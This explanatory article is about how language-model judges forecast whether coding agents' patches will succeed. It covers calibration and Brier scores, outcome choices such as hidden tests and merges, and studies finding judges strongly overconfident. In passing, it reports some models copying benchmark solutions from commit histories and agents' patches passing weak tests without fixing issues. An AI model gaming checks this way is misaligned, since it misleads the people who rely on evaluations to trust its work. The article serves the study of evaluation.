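# How well language-model judges forecast whether an agent's work will succeed

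## What the judge forecasts and how its forecasts are scored

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands and editing code, and looking at the results. When it stops, someone has to decide what to do with its work, often before the event that will settle whether the work succeeded. This event, the *outcome*, might be a test suite run or a review of the proposed change by a software project's maintainers. Before it happens, a second language model, the *judge* (also called a verifier, a critic or a reward model), can read the work and give a probability that it will succeed, called a *success forecast*.

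Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. An agent asked to repair a search identifier in OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, submitted a patch that added one line. The judge noted that the new line followed the pattern of the lines around it and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The patch then failed its hidden tests, which are automated tests that neither the agent nor the judge could see.

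If a judge gives an agent's work an 85% chance of success and the work fails, that single failure is weak evidence that the judge forecasts badly. Work that a good forecaster rates at 85% should still fail about 15 times in 100. Distinguishing a bad judge from an unlucky one requires many forecasts, their outcomes, and a way to score how well the two match.

That score matters to several kinds of user. People who review agents' work can use forecasts to decide what to check. Kaddour and colleagues describe a system in which patches with low forecasts go to a human reviewer and patches with high ones are merged without review, which is dangerous if the high forecasts are wrong. Forecasts also help a system that runs an agent many times on the same bug and can submit only one attempt. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built a judge for this purpose and tested it on 32 attempts per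 bug. It reads the whole trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's actions and observations. They also used its scores in reinforcement learning, to train a model to produce better attempts. Tests could supply those scores, but good tests are scarce, and the ones that come with real repositories are often too specific or unrelated to the bug. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, studies agents in the middle of a task, where a forecast could be used to decide whether the agent continues, checks its work or hands over to a person.

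Much of the testing of language-model judges measures how often the judge agrees with people about which of two answers is better. High agreement doesn't show that a judge can forecast success, because people can only rate what they see, and the better of two answers can still fail. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested the same judges on pairs of answers that people had ranked and on pairs where one answer was objectively right. For one judge, Alibaba's open model Qwen 32B, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 19 points on human preference and 11 on correctness. When confidence was instead measured by the size of the majority across ten runs, the gaps were 7 points for preference and 14 for correctness. Choosing between the two methods based on human ratings would therefore have meant picking the worse one for correctness for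 this judge.

### The forecast as a conditional probability

Write Y = 1 if the work succeeds and Y = 0 if it fails, and let I stand for everything the judge has in front of it when it answers. The success forecast is the judge's estimate of

P(Y = 1 | I),

the probability of success given that information. I might hold only the task description, or half a trajectory, or a finished patch together with the repository around it.

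The idea builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic. They asked language models to estimate two probabilities. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer a given question, estimated before it proposes any answer. P(True) is the probability that a particular proposed answer is correct. Kaddour and colleagues adapted P(IK) to agents as P(IS), "probability that I succeed", where success takes a long series of edits, commands and test runs instead of one recalled fact. In their set-up the same underlying model does the work and judges it, but the definition doesn't require that. When the judge has a finished patch to assess, its forecast is arguably closer to P(True) than to P(IK).

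Conditioning on I matters because two judges with different information can give different forecasts for the same patch without either making a mistake. A judge that has only the agent's 30% pass rate should forecast 0.3 for each of the agent's patches, but one that has read the code should usually give a different forecast.

It also matters whether a judge could ever be certain of the outcome. Once the patch and the hidden tests both exist, the result is fixed (unless the tests behave erratically), and a perfect judge would forecast only 0 or 1. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, study the other situation, in which people with identical records can have different outcomes. A maintainer's decision to merge a change is more like this second situation. The same proposal might reach an enthusiastic maintainer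 or one about to go on holiday, so the best possible forecast stays well away from 0 and 1.

The judge forecasts whether the agent will eventually succeed, rather than rating its latest step. Hathidara argues that the quality of a single step isn't well defined in long tasks, because many routes lead to the same goal.

### Scoring a hundred forecasts

Suppose an agent has produced 100 patches, of which 30 pass their tests. The share that succeeds, here 30%, is the *base rate*. Before the tests run, three judges estimate the probability that each patch will pass. Judge A gives every patch 0.8 and Judge B gives every patch 0.3. Judge C gives 0.6 to 40 patches, of which 24 pass, and 0.1 to the other 60, of which 6 pass.

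| Judge | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.8 for all | +0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| B: 0.3 for all | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| C: 0.6 for 40, 0.1 for 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

**Overconfidence**, the simplest of the four measures, is the mean forecast minus the base rate. Judge A's is 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5. The main finding of Kaddour and colleagues is based on this measure. Their judges running on GPT-5.2-Codex gave patches a 73% chance of passing on average, when 35% passed. Because overconfidence is an average, errors in opposite directions cancel. A judge could give Judge C's forecasts to the wrong patches, so that only 6 of the 40 patches at 0.6 pass and 24 of the 60 at 0.1 do. Its mean forecast would still be 0.3 and its overconfidence zero.

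Catching that judge takes a measure of *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition most later papers use. Applied to success forecasts, it says that among all work forecast at p, a share p should succeed, for every p between 0 and 1. No finite sample can check every p, so in practice one sorts the forecasts into bins and compares averages. The **expected calibration error** (ECE) is

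ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |success rate in bin m − mean forecast in bin m|,

where nₘ is the number of forecasts in bin m and N the total. Judge A fills one bin, with a mean forecast of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.3, so its ECE is 0.5. Judge C fills two, and in both the success rate equals the forecast (24/40 = 0.6 and 6/60 = 0.1), so its ECE is 0. For the judge with C's numbers on the wrong patches, the gaps are 0.45 and 0.30 and the ECE comes to 0.36.

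A *reliability diagram* plots the same comparison. Each bin is a point or bar, with the mean forecast on the horizontal axis and the success rate on the vertical. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, and overconfident ones fall below it. Judge A has a single point at (0.8, 0.3), far below the diagonal, while Judge B has one point on the diagonal and Judge C has two. As Guo and colleagues point out, the basic diagram doesn't show how many forecasts each bin holds, so a large gap may be based on only three patches.

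ECE's weakness is that it depends on how the forecasts are binned. If all 100 forecasts go into one wide bin, the judge with C's numbers on the wrong patches gets a perfect ECE of 0. Guo and colleagues cut the scale into equal intervals, while Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions into ten bins, and the two methods can give different figures for the same forecasts. Small samples also add noise. If each patch in a bin of ten has a true 30% chance of success, the observed rate will miss 30% by about 11 points on average through luck alone, so an ECE of 0.08 from a hundred patches is very weak evidence about the judge's calibration. For this reason, Radharapu and colleagues prefer the Kuiper statistic, which uses no bins. It orders the forecasts from lowest to highest, keeps a running total of outcome minus forecast, and takes the distance between the total's highest and lowest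 points.

The **Brier score** needs no bins either. It comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted an agreed scale of goodness for probability forecasts. In the form now usual for yes-or-no events it is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A perfect score is zero. Judge A scores 0.46, the average of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for each of the 30 passing patches and 0.8² = 0.64 for each of the 70 failing ones. Judge B scores 0.21 and Judge C scores 0.15.

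Splitting the Brier score into three parts explains these differences. When forecasts take only a few distinct values, the score is exactly a penalty for miscalibration, plus p(1 − p), where p is the base rate, minus a reward for separating good work from bad. Here p(1 − p) is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for all three judges. Judge A has a penalty of 0.5² = 0.25 and no reward. Judge B has neither. Judge C has no penalty and a reward of 0.06, because its two groups pass at rates (60% and 10%) well away from the overall 30%.

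A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate. Kadavath and colleagues noticed that their smallest models got good Brier scores on programming problems because nearly all of their programs were wrong, which made a low forecast nearly always right. In a newer example from Hathidara, training on outcomes lowered an agent's Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but only about 5% of the scored steps belonged to successful runs. At the success rates in that experiment (4.6% to 5.7%), a constant forecast at the base rate would score in the same range, so Hathidara attributes much of the drop to the agent learning the base rate. It makes sense to report the improvement over the constant forecast, 1 − Brier / p(1 − p), where p is the base rate. This is 0.29 for Judge C, zero for Judge B and −1.19 for Judge A.

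Judge B is the case to keep in mind. It is perfectly calibrated, beats Judge A by a wide margin on the Brier score, and is useless to anyone who has to pick which patches to review, because it gives the same number to all of them. What it lacks is *discrimination*, the tendency to rank successes above failures. The usual measure is **AUROC**, the chance that a randomly drawn success has a higher forecast than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting half:

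AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all success–failure pairs

With 30 successes and 70 failures, there are 2,100 pairs of one success and one failure. Judge C ranks 1,296 of them correctly and 96 incorrectly, and 708 are ties, which count as half. Its AUROC is therefore (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or about 0.79. Judges A and B each give tied forecasts for every pair, so both get 0.5, the value for guessing.

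AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. If Judge C had given 0.9 and 0.6 instead of 0.6 and 0.1, its AUROC would still be 0.79, but its ECE would rise to 0.42 and its Brier score to 0.34. Real models also show this pattern. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, both models from 2024, predict yes-or-no facts from rows of data in 31 datasets. Their median AUROCs were 0.72 and 0.71 respectively, clearly better than chance, but their median ECEs were 0.24 and 0.17. On many datasets the whole reliability curve lay on one side of the diagonal, so the models had found useful signals but their forecasts were consistently too high or too low. This fault is comparatively benign because shifting the forecasts can correct it, whereas shifting Judge B's forecasts would not help.

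AUROC also depends on which successes and failures it compares. A judge may rank successes above failures only because it can tell which tasks are easy. That helps someone deciding which tasks to give an agent, but not someone choosing among ten attempts at a single task. Hathidara computes AUROC between tasks and then within each task. For an untrained agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, AUROC over the first three steps of household tasks in a text simulation was 0.83 between tasks and 0.61 within them. Pooling forecasts from different points in a run also distorts AUROC. Over whole runs, a rule based only on the number of steps taken so far reached 0.82, against 0.74 for the agent's own stated confidence.

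Success at picking the best attempt can't replace these measures either, because it depends on the top of the ranking, and a judge can get that right while scoring the other attempts badly. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of their judge that were almost equally good at picking, raising the share of bugs fixed by 4.7 and 4.5 points. But their AUROCs differed by 0.095, and one had three times the calibration error of the other. When each was used as a training reward, the better-calibrated version gave steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

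### Why the Brier score rewards an honest forecast

A score is only safe to use as a target if a forecaster can't improve it by shading the numbers. Suppose the forecaster's real estimate is p and it reports q. With probability p the work succeeds and costs (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it fails and costs q². The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the second term. The first is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so reporting the real estimate gives the lowest expected score. Someone who thinks a patch has a 30% chance of success expects a score of 0.21 from saying 0.3, 0.25 from saying 0.1, and 0.46 from saying 0.8. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score like this *strictly proper* because the honest forecast does better in expectation than every other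 forecast.

Many reasonable-looking scores are not strictly proper. The teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists the Brier score beside two alternatives, the absolute difference |y − q| and the logarithmic loss. Under the absolute difference, the expected loss from reporting q is p + q(1 − 2p). This is linear in q, so the best report is 0 if p is below one half and 1 if p is above it. A judge tuned to that score would learn to report 0 whenever it believed the chance of success was 30%. The logarithmic loss is strictly proper, like the Brier score, but its penalty is unbounded, so a single forecast of 100% on a patch that fails makes the average infinite. The Brier penalty for the same mistake is at most 1, which makes the Brier score more practical for judges that often forecast 100%.

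AUROC and ECE are not proper scores in this sense. A judge can double every forecast below one half without changing its AUROC, as long as the forecasts stay in the same order, and it can get an ECE near zero by always forecasting the base rate. Careful studies therefore report several measures together.

### Getting a number out of the judge

The most direct way to get a forecast is to ask the judge for one. Kaddour and colleagues had their judges end with an estimate from 0 to 100, a method that works with any model, including those that provide only text. The request must be worded carefully so that confidence in the verdict isn't confused with the probability of success, which would reverse the forecast for every negative verdict. For example, a judge that outputs "this will fail, confidence 80%" has given a success forecast of 0.2. Stated estimates also tend to cluster around the same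 values. Hathidara found that the untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent, set to produce its single most likely output, gave exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks in a trial.

Another route goes through the probabilities a language model computes on the way to its text. Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), the model assigns a probability to every token it could write. Shum and colleagues trained their judge to answer with YES for a solved task and NO for an unsolved one, and took as the score

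r = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

If the model puts 0.48 on YES and 0.12 on NO, the score is 0.8, because probability on other tokens is ignored. This gives a finely graded score from a one-word answer. Kadavath and colleagues used the same method with the options True and False. Without worked examples in the prompt, their models' P(True) was close to 50% for most answers and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration much more than ranking. The method requires access to token probabilities, which not every provider offers. It is also less suited to judges that write out their reasoning first, because the probability of the final YES then depends on the argument the judge has just written.

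Repeated sampling needs no special access to the model. The same judge is run several times with some randomness, and the forecast is the share of runs that answer YES. Radharapu and colleagues tried between 5 and 30 runs and settled on 10, which takes ten times the computation of a single run and allows only eleven possible forecasts. The method measures the judge's consistency, so a judge that wrongly answers YES on every run produces a forecast of 100%. For some judges in their tests, it did worse than asking the judge to state its confidence. For Llama 70B on questions with right answers, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.20 with ten runs and 0.13 with stated confidence.

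The last method uses the judge's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, rather than its written output. Radharapu and colleagues fitted a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations at the last token, to predict whether the judge's verdict was right. They trained the probe to minimise the Brier score and left the judge unchanged. For Llama 70B on the same kind of question, the probe's ECE was 0.025. The same method could predict the success of an agent's work directly, given trajectories with known outcomes.

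The drawback is that the probe depends on those known outcomes and requires access to the model's internals. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark not used in the fitting, the Llama 70B probe was underconfident, and its ECE of 0.067 was worse than the 0.045 from stated confidence. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found a more severe version of this problem with a related method, in which they added an output for P(IK) and retrained the whole model along with it. Their largest model, trained only on trivia questions, scored an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia. On a task of completing the last word of a passage, its AUROC fell to 0.61 and its Brier score was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

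## Choosing the outcome that counts as success

The scores above all assume a known outcome Y, which records whether the work succeeded or failed. For code, evaluators have to choose which later event determines Y. A patch can pass its hidden tests and still fail a maintainer's review, so a judge that gave it a 90% chance of success would score well if Y is the test result and badly if Y is the review. Studies of coding agents mostly use one of three outcomes.

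| Outcome | What it records | When it arrives | Bad work it counts as success | Good work it counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Whether the code behaves as the tests require | As soon as the tests run | Faults the tests don't exercise | Valid fixes that differ from the one the tests expect |
| Merge decision | Whether the project took the change | Minutes to months later | Changes that got little review, or that a reviewer repaired | Duplicates and proposals nobody reviewed |
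| Maintainers' written criteria | Whether the patch meets one project's stated standards | As soon as the grading runs, but only for tasks with criteria | Faults no criterion covers | Valid designs the criteria's writer didn't foresee |

### Hidden tests

Hidden tests take little effort to run and apply the same standard to every patch. The best-known set belongs to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. Each task comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the pull request that resolved it. Some of the tests fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix. The others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

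Some incorrect patches pass their tests. According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), this happens because some tests never run the code that the patch affects, while others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially correct. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reviews a study in which 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems were incorrect. If success means passing the tests, a judge that detects such a fault and forecasts a 10% chance of success loses points even though it assessed the code correctly.

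On hard tasks, the opposite error, in which tests reject correct work, may be more common. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that the description never mentioned. For example, the tests for one task in pylint, a code checker, import a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't give that name, so a working fix that calls its function something else fails with an import error. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered functionality outside the description. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull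 request that fixed three.

OpenAI chose tasks that its model kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, the 82 faulty ones make up 16% of the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

The same audit found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the reference fix or the exact task text for some tasks, which means they had seen those tasks in training. A judge running on such a model might recognise the right patch from memory, and its accuracy on this benchmark would then overstate its accuracy on new code.

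OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice too in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI used an automated filter to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. Investigator agents then reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, which was that 200 were broken. Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. The largest disagreement was over tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. It has some interest in that conclusion, since its own models' failures look better if the tests are at fault.

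However, the best models were already passing 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% are broken, at least a tenth of the tasks are broken ones that a model passed anyway, through weak tests, lucky guesses or prior knowledge of the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

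### Asking maintainers about patches that pass

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared passing the tests with satisfying a maintainer. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues. The patches came from agents running on five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. For its main analysis, METR had the maintainers review only patches that had passed the tests and counted the rest as rejected.

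The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason. To see how consistent such decisions are, METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

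METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches solve 34% of tasks to the maintainers' satisfaction gets an adjusted 50%. After this adjustment, the models' success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' decisions than by the tests (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points without it. Even allowing for the inconsistency, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest, which suggests that maintainers of different projects have rather different standards for an acceptable patch.

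Some of the rejections were for code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's conventions, which tests aren't designed to measure. But maintainers also rejected patches because they broke other code or didn't fix the issue at all, which better tests could have caught. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the issue. Much of the improvement with Claude 4 Opus came from patches that failed only on quality, where earlier patches had failed the tests.

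METR cautions that the gap doesn't show that agents are incapable of mergeable work, because they had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after the first review. The maintainers also reviewed without continuous integration, the automated checks that usually run on every proposed change. The sample was small, with three of 12 projects, and the newest model dates from September 2025, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

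METR also looked for good patches that the tests had rejected, and found them on only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit suggests the problem is more common, but the difference may come from the tasks and models each examined. METR's sample was small and not random, and its older models failed many tasks through their own errors, while OpenAI audited tasks that a stronger model had failed. As agents improve, faulty tests should account for a growing share of their failures and of a judge's apparent mistakes.

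### Merge decisions on real projects

METR's maintainers had to decide on every patch they received, but pull requests on GitHub often close for reasons that have little to do with the code. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests from five coding agents. Only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% closed for workflow reasons, such as being replaced by a different pull request. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Some of those were presumably bad code as well, so the share of agent failures could be between 36% and 69%.

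Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sampled 600 unmerged pull requests from agents and found that more failed through neglect (about 38% closed without any meaningful human review) than through faults in the code (22%). They also found that 23% duplicated other work. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) summarises earlier research on pull requests in general, which also found technical reasons behind only a small minority of rejections. A patch doesn't show whether someone else has already submitted the same fix, which limits how well any judge can forecast merges from code alone.

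A merge is also weaker evidence of good work than it seems. Among 364 merged pull requests, Peralta and colleagues found that reviewers had added their own commits to 7.7% before merging, and that the agent had revised another 7.7% after feedback. In these cases, a judge that made its forecast when the pull request opened assessed a different version from the one merged. Many other merges happen too fast for careful review. In the data from *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. Bots made some of these merges, but the records don't show which.

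### Maintainers' standards as written criteria

A third approach is to have maintainers write down their requirements before any agent attempts the task. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks built this way. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. The publisher, Cognition, is reporting on its own benchmark and competes in the same market with its coding agent, Devin.

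Every criterion is either a blocker, meaning the maintainer would not merge a patch that fails it, or a non-blocker, such as readability. A patch that meets all the blockers passes, and its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Passing is the more natural outcome to forecast because it is a yes-or-no event.

Many of the checks are ordinary programs. Hidden tests check behaviour, and shell commands check the build and the formatting. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug. In one C++ task, the agent had to route all warning messages through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output was identical, so no test of current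 behaviour would have caught the problem, but the patch failed a blocker because it would break if someone later changed where warnings go.

A language model does part of the grading. It scores code quality against a written prompt and can check whether changes stay within the right part of a file. It also rewrites tests to fit the names and wording in an agent's solution, which addresses the `get_annotation` problem but lets the model influence which solutions pass. If these grades are then used to score another language model as a judge, and both models overlook the same kind of fault, the judge will seem more accurate than it is. A study of judges could reduce this risk by using only the criteria that ordinary programs check, or by having people regrade a sample.

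Each task's author tests the criteria by trying to get a bad solution accepted and a valid but unusual one rejected. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere they give 81% as the reduction in false positives alone, compared with SWE-Bench Pro. Outsiders can't easily check either claim because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, for example, takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard.

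Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has 43% more blocking criteria. More of them cover requirements that a careful agent should infer, such as fixing the same bug in neighbouring code. In 80% of tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request the project merged, partly because Cognition's audits kept finding subtle faults in the originals. Code that expert maintainers had merged often fell short of the written standard.

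The choice of criteria also changes how agents rank. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promoted the company's own model with a score of 50.0% on version 1.1, which placed it third among the eight models that Cognition later compared on both versions. On version 2.0 it scored 23.9% and came sixth, while Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. Cognition published these results even though they were worse for its own model, which is some evidence in the benchmark's favour.

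### What a noisy outcome does to a judge's score

Suppose that what one really wants to know is whether a patch is acceptable, and the only available outcome is whether a maintainer accepted it. Let b be the chance that a maintainer accepts an acceptable patch and a the chance that one accepts an unacceptable patch. Among patches of which a share q is acceptable,

acceptance rate = a + (b − a) × q.

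*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) uses this relation to study calibration when the labels come from fallible annotators, such as doctors reading scans. METR's human patches suggest that b is about 0.68. If we assume for simplicity that a is zero, a judge that recognises acceptable work perfectly and gives it a probability of 100% will look overconfident by 32 points on those patches, because maintainers will accept only 68% of that work.

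Of 100 patches, 50 are acceptable. This judge assesses the quality of every patch correctly, forecasting 1 for the acceptable patches and 0 for the rest, but maintainers accept only 34 of the acceptable ones. Measured against the maintainers' decisions, its overconfidence, ECE and Brier score are each 0.16, and its AUROC is 0.88.

Whether the judge was wrong depends on the question it was asked. If the question was how likely a maintainer was to accept the patch, the right answer was 68%, and 100% was overconfident. If the question was about the patch's quality, acceptance was the wrong outcome to score the answer against. Even an excellent judge will look overconfident if the prompt asks whether a patch is "correct" but the score depends on whether it was merged, so the prompt should name the event that will be used to score the forecast.

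The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, which gives a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%, and because some of the rejected human patches may have had real faults that the first reviewers missed. METR's adjustment also assumes that maintainers never accept an unacceptable patch (*a* = 0 in the formula above). If they accept 10% of such patches, an acceptance rate of 34% implies that 41% of the work is acceptable, rather than METR's 50%.

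Hanada and Futami point out that collecting more patches doesn't remove this bias. A majority vote doesn't necessarily remove it either. If three maintainers each accept good work 68% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them will accept it 76% of the time. Adjusting the judge to match the noisy outcomes can make its forecasts worse, because it would lower the perfect judge's forecast to 68% for work that is certainly acceptable.

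They correct the labels before computing the calibration error, replacing each label A (1 or 0) with (A − a) / (b − a). With b at 0.68 and a at zero, an acceptance counts as 1.47 and a rejection as 0, so the corrected labels have the right average. If a and b are unknown, they can be estimated under certain conditions from several independent labels for each item. The method assumes that, for work of a given true quality, the labelling errors don't depend on the judge's forecast. This assumption is doubtful for code, because a bad patch that looks convincing may well persuade both the judge and the maintainer.

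### Pull requests that are still open

Another problem with using merge decisions is that some haven't been made when the researcher collects the data. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, counted 33,596 agent pull requests, of which 71.5% had been merged, 21.6% had closed without a merge and 6.9% were still open. Excluding the open ones gives a merge rate of 76.8%. The eventual rate could be from 71.5%, if none of the open ones are merged, to 78.4%, if all are.

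The bias is probably toward merges, because rejections tend to take longer. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) covers 49,770 pull requests to Galaxy, a platform for scientific computing. Merged pull requests took 9.5 days on average and all decided ones took 20.9 days, which implies an average of about 111 days for rejections. Data collected early will therefore include most of the merges but miss many of the rejections.

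If 70 of 100 new pull requests will eventually be merged, a judge that gives each a 0.7 probability of merging has no overall bias. If the project has merged 60 and rejected 10 after a week, the merge rate among the decided requests is 86%, so the judge looks underconfident by 16 points. Counting the 30 open requests as failures makes it look overconfident by 10 points. Open requests also distort comparisons between agents, because the share still open varies. Nachuma and Zibran found that share notably higher for GitHub's Copilot than for the other agents.

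The simplest solution is to put a deadline in the question, such as "merged within 60 days of opening", and to score only pull requests that are at least that old. Each then has a definite outcome, because one still open on day 60 counts as a failure. Researchers who can't wait that long can report the two bounds or use survival analysis, which treats the outcome of an open pull request as not yet known. *Will It Survive?* (2026) applies survival analysis to a later outcome, how long merged code lasts before someone changes it, though a change doesn't necessarily mean the code was faulty.

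## Forecasting whether code will pass hidden tests

Hidden tests are the easiest outcome to check a judge's forecasts against. In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues used them to test whether a judge forecasts better after seeing more of the agent's work. They randomly chose 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where a typical task requires changing about 107 lines across four files. Agents attempted the tasks, and their patches passed 35% of the time with GPT-5.2-Codex, 22% with Gemini 3 Pro and 27% with Claude Opus 4.5.

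The judge always ran on the same model as the agent, so differences between its forecasts came from the information it had and the prompt it received. There were four conditions:

- Before the work, the judge had the task description and the repository. It could read and search files and look through the version history.
- During the work, it read the trajectory so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps.
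- After the work, it read the finished patch and could explore the repository with the patch applied.
- After the work with a bug-hunting prompt, it had the same material, but its instructions were to look for faults.

Judges had read-only access throughout, so they could not see the test results. They also could not attempt a fix before the agent did and then anchor on their own partial solution. Because they could judge the code only by reading it, a reviewer who can run the patch might do considerably better.

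### High forecasts for good and bad patches alike

| Model (pass rate) | When the judge forecast | Mean forecast | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before the work | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | After the work | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | After, bug-hunting prompt | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before the work | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
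| | After the work | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | After, bug-hunting prompt | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before the work | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | After the work | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After, bug-hunting prompt | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

With the standard prompt, judges that saw the finished patch gave mean forecasts 34 to 55 percentage points above the pass rates. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failing patches were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for passing patches were below 30%.

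Using an agent's own pass rate as the forecast for every patch would have given a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. All nine Brier scores in the table are worse than the agent's score here, so anyone who already knew the pass rate would have forecast better with it than with the judge's unadjusted numbers.

Faulty tests could account for part of the gap. The prompt asked for the probability that the patch was correct, and OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. If the sample contained 30 broken tasks and all of them failed a good patch, the true success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the mean forecasts of 73%, 77% and 61%. The margin for Claude is only four points, but the assumption is extreme, since some broken tasks pass bad patches.

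### Better ranking before the work, perhaps

All three models ranked outcomes slightly better before the work than after it, although they had strictly less information beforehand. AUROC was higher by 0.04 for GPT, 0.09 for Claude and 0.02 for Gemini.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch anchors the judge on how plausible the code looks, at the expense of how hard the task is. Their example is a task in the web browser qutebrowser, which needed a setting for a new dark-mode policy in its underlying engine. Before the work, the judge gave a 45% chance of success. It named the biggest risk as knowing the exact key that the engine expects, which was hard to establish without an outside reference. After the work, the judge noted that the patch added the new value and handled the different engine versions, described the logic as sound, and forecast 82%. The patch failed. The presence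 of a plausible key in the patch was not evidence that it was the right one. (Why plausible work is so persuasive is a subject for a later section.)

It isn't strange that a judge can rank outcomes without seeing any work, because some tasks are harder than others and this is partly visible in advance. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts success on coding tasks with a model from educational testing, which in its simplest form is

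P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

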